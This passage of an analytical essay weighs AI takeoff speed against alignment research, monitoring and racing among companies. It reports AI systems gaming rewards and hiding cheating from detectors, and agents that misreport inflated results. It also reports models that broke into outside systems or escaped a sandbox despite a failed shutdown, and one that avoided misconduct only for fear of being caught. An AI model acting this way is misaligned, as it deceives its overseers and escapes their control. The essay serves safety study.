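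Another detector, which the researchers had trained on the model's behaviour and left out of that run's penalty, still flagged 96% of the cheating. When they used this detector for the penalty in separate runs, honest solutions that also passed hidden tests rose to 16–17% of attempts, from 3–6% under ordinary training. Only strong penalties suppressed the shortcuts. A broader detector based on the text of the code also kept working for 240 steps, so the detector that failed did so because it was too narrow.

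This is evidence that training on visible faults doesn't always hide the rest. But the runs were short, and the researchers could use hidden tests to check whether a solution worked. If people can't check a system's work unaided, researchers may have no similar way to check a detector's accuracy.

Many faults are also still easy to see. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and studied 681 runs in which agents cheated. In 404 of them (59%), the agent named the shortcut in its own text or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 291 of those runs, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. A manager would have to read the whole report and understand the task to catch this.

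Extra time during takeoff can therefore help or harm, depending on how developers use it. If they keep training away whatever their monitors flag, each generation may show fewer faults than the last while hidden ones accumulate. Developers can check whether the faults are gone by keeping some detectors out of training, as in HACKTRACE.

### Not knowing what to look for

Developers can only train away the faults that they or their tools look for. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests a method that searches for a model's bad habits during training and penalises each one it finds. On tasks such as clinical counselling, several common habits became much rarer but never vanished. Another pattern kept spreading until the method added a penalty that explicitly covered it.

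Anyone who read the model's answers in that experiment could have seen the habit. The danger is harder to notice in Wentworth's example of a fusion generator. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap one that people can build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the inventor shares it online. Nobody has asked whether the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have said yes, but it had no reason to bring this up. Testing how well the generator produces power doesn't reveal the danger either, and once the plans are public, somebody will eventually work out how to make the bomb.

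This catastrophe would be misuse, since someone has to build the bomb deliberately, but an accident can happen in the same way. Developers might test whether a research agent does good research and never ask what it does with spare computing power. A slower takeoff gives people longer to think of that question, but the extra time doesn't help much if the dangerous design is already in wide use when they do.

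An AI could suggest the questions itself, but people would then have to judge its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, a process that looks to the lord like a strange ritual with dung and charcoal. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and listening to the two of them argue won't settle it. He could mix some powder and see, but then he would be following instructions he doesn't understand to make something that may blow up. (Choosing better human experts has a similar problem, because people who know little about a subject find it hard to tell good experts from bad ones.)

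Leaded petrol shows how long a harm can take to appear. It made engines run more smoothly, but it also slowly poisoned people. Wentworth argues that only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. In effect, the public's use of leaded petrol became that test. A slower takeoff helps with this kind of fault only if it lasts long enough for the harm to appear. An eight-year takeoff might reveal a harm that takes five years to appear, but not one that takes thirty.

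AI companies can also miss a fault for months even when it leaves a record they could check. An early version of Anthropic's Claude broke into outside systems during testing in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). Anthropic discovered this only in August, although it had already checked. If a six-month takeoff had begun in January, it would have ended before the discovery.

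Discovering a failure quickly isn't always enough to stop it. Ynet also describes an OpenAI agent that got onto the internet from a test environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent carried on for more than two hours.

### Goals that nobody can measure

Trial and error also needs a way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, you can try different ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. But there is no such quick check if you want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because he may feel well informed whether you helped him or skilfully manipulated him.

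A police force with a target for reported crime has the same difficulty. It can lower the figure by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and each round of trial and error makes it better at lowering the figure. For AI, Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing such failures, choosing better measures and restricting the worst practices. Eventually, he expects, the systems will become too complicated for human reasoning to keep up, and people will gradually lose control without a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

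A slow takeoff gives people more time to correct the measures used to train and judge AI systems, but it also gives the systems more time to get better at satisfying bad measures. GPT-4o's flattery, which users' ratings had encouraged, was an early and mild example of a system satisfying a bad measure. OpenAI corrected the flattery because it was blatant, and a subtler form might have gone uncorrected.

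Wentworth told his critic that this argument mattered a great deal to his confidence that trial and error fails. The critic replied that Christiano, who made the argument, thought the effect much less important and put the chance of failure far below 100%. This suggests that the argument can't support near-certainty by itself, though it doesn't refute Wentworth.

### Could a very careful team succeed?

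*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a post from October 2025, asks whether Wentworth's failures would defeat even an exceptionally careful team. The team is trying to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown and helps people find its mistakes. The team starts with Yunna, an imaginary system roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people who think fast and work well together. Yunna already behaves corrigibly in situations that resemble its training, but its idea of corrigibility is flawed.

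The post assumes unusually good conditions. Yunna thinks in text that people can read. Specialists study its internal workings, and security staff try to break their own defences and set traps to tempt Yunna into misbehaving. The man in charge is wise and cautious, and he has no competitors to worry about. The post still argues that the plan would be reckless in reality and would probably fail, but it doesn't share Wentworth's certainty that it would fail.

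The author groups the failures into three kinds and gives a rough, deliberately high guess at the chance that each brings disaster: 25% for jumps in ability, 50% for deception and hidden faults, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for or how to measure it. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

The author calls this thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on the guesses. If the team could halve the danger posed by confusion, to 35%, its chance of success would rise to about 24%. If it instead removed every jump in ability, the chance would be only 15%. On these numbers, a perfectly continuous takeoff would help less than a better understanding of what to aim for.

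The author was more hopeful about deception because even a roughly corrigible system should try to find and report any schemes in its own mind. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that training can reward Yunna for text that looks like the result of such a search but can't directly reward the search itself, and that faking the text may well be easier than searching.

The author compared this to teaching algebra. A student who passes one test may have cheated or memorised a few tricks. If the student also answers harder questions with the teacher out of the room, and can explain the principles, the teacher eventually has good reason to believe the student understands. The author conceded that goals are harder to test than skills, especially in an AI that knows people are watching. But researchers could run isolated copies of the AI in settings that appear unmonitored, and the results would be at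 least some evidence.

Wentworth thought that indirect measurements are often worthless in practice. People who can't measure what they care about measure something easier that they think is related, and they frequently misunderstand the relationship so badly that the result is no more useful than a coin toss. He advised ignoring such measurements altogether.

Wentworth's advice goes too far as a general rule. In the HACKTRACE experiments, one detector became worse than useless while another kept working, and the researchers could tell which was which because they had a separate way to identify cheating. The advice is much more persuasive where no such check exists. Much of the value of a slow takeoff may therefore depend on whether researchers can build reliable checks on weaker systems and show that they still work on stronger ones.

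### Models that stay inside companies

By late 2026 some of the most capable models had no public users. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind.

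On 24 November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models (summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, and that the most advanced systems hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

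These accounts are anonymous and don't show how often the models behave this way. But they describe two of the failures Wentworth identifies, deception and training that hides faults, at companies whose staff can study the models closely.

Holding back a model protects the public from some of its faults but doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic told Axios. A model inside a company can still escape from a test environment, or pass its faults on to the next model through the code and data it produces. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise in which companies would offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would let some outsiders learn about the models, although researchers warned that internal testing and use carry risks too.

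Secrecy also limits who can learn from trial and error. A company's staff may find technical faults, but they are a poor sample of the people a model could affect, so they won't discover how it changes schools or elections, or how it affects lonely people who talk to it every night. Governments can't adapt their laws to abilities they don't know about, and independent researchers can't test the model without access to it.

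*On Google's Safety Plan* points out that a new release can look like a big jump to users even when developers have seen steady progress. If a company keeps three generations of models to itself and then releases the fourth, the public sees four generations of progress at once. Takeoff could then be slow and continuous for the company but sudden for the rest of society.

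## How much would extra years before takeoff help to solve alignment?

Trial and error won't expose every fault, so developers will have to understand very capable systems well enough to prevent some faults in advance. Researchers have to do part of this work in sequence, because one result supplies the ideas or tools for the next. If takeoff starts soon, they may not have finished when AI becomes capable enough for a failure to be fatal. This is the unsolved-problem argument that shorter timelines are more dangerous.

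Even a long takeoff can be too short to finish alignment research. If takeoff lasts eight years and the remaining research takes nine, anyone who waits until takeoff begins to start will finish a year late. One useful year of work beforehand would have been enough. Nobody knows how long the research will take, so even someone who is certain of a slow takeoff has a reason to start early.

A solution also has to spread to every organisation that can train a dangerous system. Scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, but other ideas have spread much faster. Mathematicians can agree on a new proof within months, and concern about biased algorithms spread through AI research and policy in about five years. However, AI researchers still have no settled method for removing bias, as bridge builders do for keeping bridges up.

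### Why more researchers can't replace years

Alignment researcher Nate Soares explains the problem with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If somebody brings AGI forward by two years, the researchers run out of time, even if whatever sped up AGI also gets all 900 person-years of divisible work done.

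Soares was responding to people who work on making AI more capable and say their work advances alignment even more than it advances capabilities. He thinks they speed up research that many people working at once could do anyway, and use up calendar time that nobody can get back.

Soares's examples of sequential work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. He also thinks a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation, who learn the old framework well enough to see its flaws and are young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough at any level of funding. Soares considers even 25 years fast. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

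A reader objected that these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, while engineering speeds up a lot when more people work on it, as it does in wartime. Someone replied that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle. Once researchers had a framework, an enormous number of engineers could help apply it.

Extra people can help with the sequential part by pursuing several lines of theory at once, which makes it more likely that one of them is right. Another reader pointed out that researchers may also learn from the divisible work which line to pursue. But neither shortens a 25-year project to five years.

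In the toy model, two years decide the outcome if AGI is 26 years away, but make no difference if it is 40 or 10 years away. As of December 2026, takeoff is perhaps two years away, so a project that needs 25 years at human speed would fail with or without a short delay. The value of an extra year is less extreme when the length of the project is uncertain. If someone thinks the remaining sequence of work is equally likely to take any length of time from 0 to 25 years, and that AI won't speed it up, each extra year adds 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time. A two-year delay therefore adds 8 points, which is a lot when the alternative is catastrophe, but most of the danger would remain.

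### Is a year near the end worth more?

A year spent studying powerful systems may teach researchers more than many years without them. *Are short timelines actually bad?* argues that time spent demonstrating dangers and testing solutions is far more valuable than time in front of a whiteboard. A reader of Soares's post gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. People can't make much sense of the patterns that a small network learns from handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those that a much deeper network learns from a large collection of photographs, so someone who had only the small network might have given up.

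Soares imagines a conscientious researcher who wants to develop more capable AI and then stop just before it becomes dangerous. The researcher argues that few calendar years may be left at that point, but many more person-years, because the best scientists will want to work on alignment once they can study a misaligned mind. Soares doubts that anyone could stay at that point for long, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, companies publish or fail to protect their secrets, and excited people persuade themselves that it is safe to carry on. Even if many new scientists did join, Soares thinks they would arrive too late for the alignment work that must be done in sequence.

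Events at OpenAI in 2026 fit the prediction that people work harder on safety as danger gets closer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and growth picked up after the July security incident involving Hugging Face. The increase came from new hires and researchers who moved from other work. Adding people helps with the part of the work that can be divided among them, which Soares doesn't consider the bottleneck.

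A similar argument took place in February 2023, after the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad" for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe. A commenter answered that later time was significantly more valuable than time in 2023, and that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe. The commenter still thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, but thought it fairly likely that they would later decide that really good safety work had begun only when researchers had systems whose risks they could study. In that case, safety work in 2023 would have mattered so little compared with later work that faster progress that year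 was a good thing.

A reply on Conjecture's side agreed that progress had become harmful, but dated the change a little earlier, to GPT-2. It also warned that alarming systems don't reliably lead to more safety work, noting that greater awareness of AI risk had led some people to build more capable AI faster.

If one late year is worth ten early ones, two years before takeoff are worth only about ten weeks during it. Someone who believed this should give up the two years for any extension of takeoff longer than that, provided that hurrying really would extend it. But the ratio can't be the same for all research. *Are short timelines actually bad?* points out that the work people can do without powerful systems typically takes the most sequential time. Early years are therefore relatively good for laying theoretical foundations, and late ones for experiments.

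The objection is also weaker now than it was when AI could do much less. Researchers could use a year added before takeoff in 2027 for experiments as well as theory, because they already have models that cheat, recognise tests and hide their reasoning. They often don't need the strongest models. HACKTRACE, the study of how training can hide cheating from detectors, used a small coding model. With extra time, researchers could do much more work of that kind even if AI made no further progress.

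### Using each generation to align the next

AI might do the missing research. Under this plan, developers align a system that is about as good as a human researcher, use it to work out how to align a somewhat stronger one, and repeat. For this to work, people and their aligned AI must learn to control each new system before anyone builds it, a condition that a reader of Soares's post called "alignment escape velocity". The reader expected this to require an agreement not to build systems more powerful than people know how to align.

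A little algebra shows how the plan changes the value of early years. Let S be the years of sequential research still needed at today's pace, T the years before takeoff, and N the years of takeoff before AI becomes capable enough for a failure to be fatal. Let k be the number of years' worth of progress, at today's pace, that researchers and their AI make in each year of takeoff. They finish in time if

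T + kN ≥ S

If S is ten years, k has to be at least as large as the figures in this table:

| | One usable year of takeoff | Four usable years of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Two years before takeoff** | 8 | 2 |
| **Four years before takeoff** | 6 | 1.5 |

Two extra years before takeoff make the task easier in both columns, though they help less than three extra years during takeoff or a large increase in k. But AI good enough to speed up alignment research will also speed up capabilities research, which makes N smaller.

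How large k could get depends partly on whether AI can shorten a sequence of steps or only add workers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a robot factory that assigns more and more of today's engineers to raising its productivity. However many it adds, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run can't start until earlier parts finish, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

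AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of education. They can also become more intelligent, which hiring more people doesn't accomplish. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

These limits also apply to capabilities research, so they could slow takeoff and give people more time. They are bad for safety mainly if alignment research is more sequential than capabilities research. One reader of Soares's post suspected that he believed this, and that developers might reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, with few new insights. But theoretical work doesn't have to wait for long training runs, and an AI that thinks quickly might do in weeks the years of solitary thought that Soares describes.

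### Can people check the work?

The plan to automate alignment research relies on research being easier to check than to do. A student can often follow a proof they could never have found, and if alignment is similar, people could supervise AI researchers much cleverer than themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that a lot of alignment research isn't like this. Many of its tasks, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging them.

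The paper describes how a company could release a misaligned system by accident, even if its automated researchers don't sabotage their work. Developers train these researchers to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. These may look nothing like human mistakes, or be in arguments that no human can follow. Automated researchers built from the same model and data may also make the same error, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. The company could end up relying on a very convincing safety assessment that is wrong. The paper concludes that developers must train AI to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably, which is itself a difficult alignment problem.

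Critics of the plan add that nobody knows how hard alignment is, that nobody has used AI to solve a problem like it, and that a failure could kill everyone. Steam power shows how experience with one machine can leave people unprepared for the problems of the next. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and others improved on it over the following decades. Pumps stay in place, so nobody working on them had needed brakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, reportedly without brakes, and is said to have driven it into a wall.

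OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But OpenAI says it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI that then does the same.

### What automated researchers had achieved by late 2026

Two experiments at Anthropic tested parts of the plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This imitates people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

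(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the strong student's score when it trains on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents closed 97% of it within five days, for about $18,000.

Results outside the original task were weaker. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no measurable difference, though they suspect they applied it badly. The agents tended to converge on a few ideas unless the researchers gave each a different direction. They also found ways to cheat, such as picking the most common answer to a mathematics problem. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving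 from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, comes closer to one generation of models aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that still lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

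In the rest of the study, agents reduced ten kinds of failure in smaller models. On deception they closed 85% of the gap on average, while the methods that human safety researchers proposed closed 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing results. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

This is evidence for the plan, but only for faults researchers can already measure. Anthropic chose failures that a benchmark could measure and left out harder tasks, such as finding what a model knows but doesn't reveal. It didn't test whether the improvements last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A stronger model that recognised the safety tests might also score well on them without being any safer.

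Epoch AI, a research group, ran a different kind of test, in which agents had to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier techniques.

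Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

The study shows that these two models couldn't independently match one good piece of human research in 2026. It doesn't rule out AI doing alignment research, since the task was to improve capabilities and Anthropic's agents had done well on some alignment problems. It is also weak evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028. Newer models scored higher, although Owen and Bye think GPT-6 Astra did so mostly because it recalled the human method. The misleading reports matter more for alignment. Epoch's researchers could catch the inflated scores because they had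 a reliable way to measure performance, but someone given a new theory of how to align superintelligence may have no comparable way to check it.

AI has also struggled with open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts, though they knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when automated reviews criticised their work, they added caveats instead of trying something new. Abandoning hard ideas so early would be a serious weakness in the kind of research Soares has in mind.

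Progress is still fast. OpenAI estimates that the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. They were trying to make a training program run faster, so it was easy to see whether they had succeeded.

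On this evidence, AI can already do some of the divisible work in alignment and may soon do most of it. There is much less evidence that it can shorten the sequential part or do research that people can't easily check. Extra years before takeoff still seem most valuable in those two areas, and researchers could use some of the time to find better ways to check AI's work.

### Takeoff in 2027, 2035 or 2045

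Forethought, a research organisation, compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These are some of the differences it expects that bear on accidents:

| Full automation by the end of | Conditions when it arrives |
|---|---|
| 2027 | No major US government investment in safety research, no binding international agreements, and little time to use controlled AI workers before superintelligence |
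| 2035 | A decade of experience with AI at least as capable as early 2026 models, and institutions better able to adopt new systems |
| 2045 | Two more decades of work by safety researchers, and possibly a lot of human-level AI labour available during takeoff |

Forethought expects a lower risk of AI takeover with longer timelines. Safety research would have more money and people, and society would have eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines. That would help because the most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important systems from attack. If ability rose suddenly, the weaker models would be too far behind to do these jobs.

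Extra years could greatly increase the resources for alignment research. Forethought puts past growth in the effective altruism community, which has supported a lot of AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. In eight years, a field growing at 10% about doubles, and one growing at 25% becomes about six times as large. But more money and people mostly help with work that researchers can divide among themselves. If Soares is right, the knowledge that accumulates over the extra years matters more.

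Forethought's main counterpoint is that current training methods may be unusually safe. Today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. This would probably be much harder with an AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Superintelligence is more likely to be built with today's methods if it comes soon, while a long delay gives developers time to switch to less safe ones.

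In the 2023 argument over Conjecture's post, the reply on Conjecture's side took nearly the opposite view, calling the current approach one of the worse ones for safety. It said that systems that reason with explicit symbols, or small networks that each solve part of a problem, would be better. It agreed that a system trained purely by reinforcement learning, without language, would be worse still. Both views could be correct, since they compare today's methods with different alternatives.

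A model's understanding of human values is useful only if the model acts on it. Gemini 4 Argon understood what researchers would think if it hijacked a compiler, but the reason it gave for not doing so was that they would find out. Developers are also adding more reinforcement learning to models first trained on human text. So even if superintelligence arrives soon, it could have less of the advantage Forethought describes.

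Forethought nevertheless thinks it quite likely that longer timelines are safer overall. Its numerical estimates cover how good the future would be if people avoid a takeover, so they don't measure how much accident risk an extra year removes. The comparison also differs somewhat from the choice facing an AI company. One reason AI might arrive as late as 2045 is that it turns out to be hard to improve, which would slow takeoff too. A company that deliberately waits gains time for research and preparation but doesn't make AI harder to improve.

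## Does a slow takeoff increase the pressure to release unsafe models?

Extra time during takeoff makes AI safer only if companies use it to find and fix faults, and competition may stop them. The LessWrong commenter who preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff gave this as a main reason. In a slow takeoff, companies earn a lot of money from AI for years before it can cause a catastrophe. The profits attract new companies and investors. A company whose income depends on selling the best available model then has to keep releasing better ones before its competitors do.

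Delaying a release also costs a company more when takeoff is slow. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month, and holding back a model for extra testing permanently sends 5% of its customers to a rival. The company loses $300 million if takeoff ends in six months and $4.8 billion if it ends in eight years.

Growth may also make a company harder to persuade to pay for safety. If safe systems cost 10% more to build, the founders of a small laboratory might agree to pay, but the executives of a trillion-dollar company answer to shareholders and probably reached their positions by defending their budgets. The real cost can be higher than 10%. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

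But a company that expects to sell AI for another eight years also has more to lose from a scandal and more time to win back customers who left during a delay. A long takeoff could even reduce competition if one developer uses its size to build a lead that no rival can close.

### When a small lead decides everything

A fast takeoff could make the race more intense. If takeoff lasts three months, a company that starts two months ahead finishes when its rival is a third of the way through. Both companies know this beforehand, so each has a strong reason to skip a month of testing.

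*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first developer to deploy AGI gains decisive control and the second gets nothing. Racing is then rational even when it could kill everyone, because a small chance of controlling the technology safely is better than none. The paper proposes making the winner share the prize, so that coming second is less disastrous, and making developers liable for unsafe deployment, so that winning through carelessness is less attractive.

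A slow takeoff may bring in more competitors, while a fast one may make losing to them worse. Economists and AI researchers have built models that include both effects.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of this kind is from 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

- Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
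- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters. Giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

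The teams settle at a level of safety from which none of them can gain by moving alone. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

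s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
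| **Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, µ = 4, e = 1** | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| **Five teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, while making skill more important always reduces it. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. When teams know everyone's skill, the leader needs only a large enough margin to discourage the team in second place, so two teams that are almost level take hardly any precautions. When teams know only their own skill, weak teams take more risks than strong ones.

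Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled on safety. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The model doesn't include time, but it can still be used to compare the two worries about takeoff speed. Suppose a fast takeoff has two teams that each think losing is as bad as a disaster. With µ = 2 and everyone's skill known, the risk is 42%. If a slow takeoff attracts three more teams but halves enmity, because the losers can still run profitable businesses, the risk rises slightly to 45%. If enmity instead falls to a quarter of its original level, the risk drops to 27%. Whether a slow takeoff is riskier therefore depends on whether the extra competitors raise the risk more than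 the lower enmity reduces it, and nobody has measured either effect.

The teams in this model also choose their safety level only once, whereas companies in a slow takeoff release many systems and can respond to what their rivals do.

### What happens in longer races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) focuses on the length of the race. In its model, developers must complete *W* steps to reach AI supremacy. Each step brings a benefit *b*, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*. Being careful lowers a developer's payoff at every step. Careless developers avoid this loss and move *s* times as fast, but they may be caught and lose that step's benefit, or suffer a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

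In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more per step than the steps themselves, there are three possible outcomes. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, they depend on the chance of disaster as follows:

| Chance of disaster for a careless developer | What is best for developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
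| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

The middle range, between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), is the only one where regulation solves a problem that the developers can't solve themselves.

Careful developers do much better in a long race. At a 60% chance of disaster, careless strategies dominate short races, but careful ones take over when the race is long. One of these careful strategies is to start out careful and then copy the rival's last move. Most of the income in a long race comes from the individual steps, so a company has more to lose by getting caught or destroying itself.

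This seems to contradict the commenter, who expected a longer takeoff to increase race pressure. However, Han and colleagues don't let the number of competitors grow as the race gets longer. A race is also long or short only in comparison with the prize. In their main example *b* is 4 and *B* is 10,000, so the prize per step equals the benefit of a step when there are 2,500 steps. If the prize were 100 times larger, the same point would come at 250,000 steps. A company whose leaders believe that superintelligence is worth vastly more than their current sales might behave as if even an eight-year takeoff were a short race. (The steps also include the years before takeoff, so the model is partly about timelines.)

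The number of companies matters more in a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More money per firm always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number, it can also reduce the risk because firms can afford more safety work, but above that number, more money makes things worse.

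A slow takeoff may not stay slow if its early profits attract many competitors, because they speed up progress. Someone who wants a slow takeoff because it allows more testing has to explain what will keep it slow.

### When rivals can restrain one another

Companies may be able to slow down without a government forcing them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) analyses two firms that can each pause, race at full speed or do anything in between. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

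A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and fall at rate β as its rival's improves. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace together, because either would gain by racing. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and endless racing isn't. Between these two thresholds, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

For example, let α = 2 and β = 1, and let the hazard be a constant 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it advances at nine-tenths of full speed, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.2, so the same hazard deters them from racing. Faster safety research weakens the incentive to race because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth.

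In this model, firms slow the takeoff by restraining each other, and they do so only when they are afraid enough. If AI looks harmless during its first profitable years, they will probably race during those years, and the race can be hard to reverse. Once safety has fallen far enough behind, even evenly matched firms prefer to keep going, because they would lose too much growth by waiting for it to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster while they waited.

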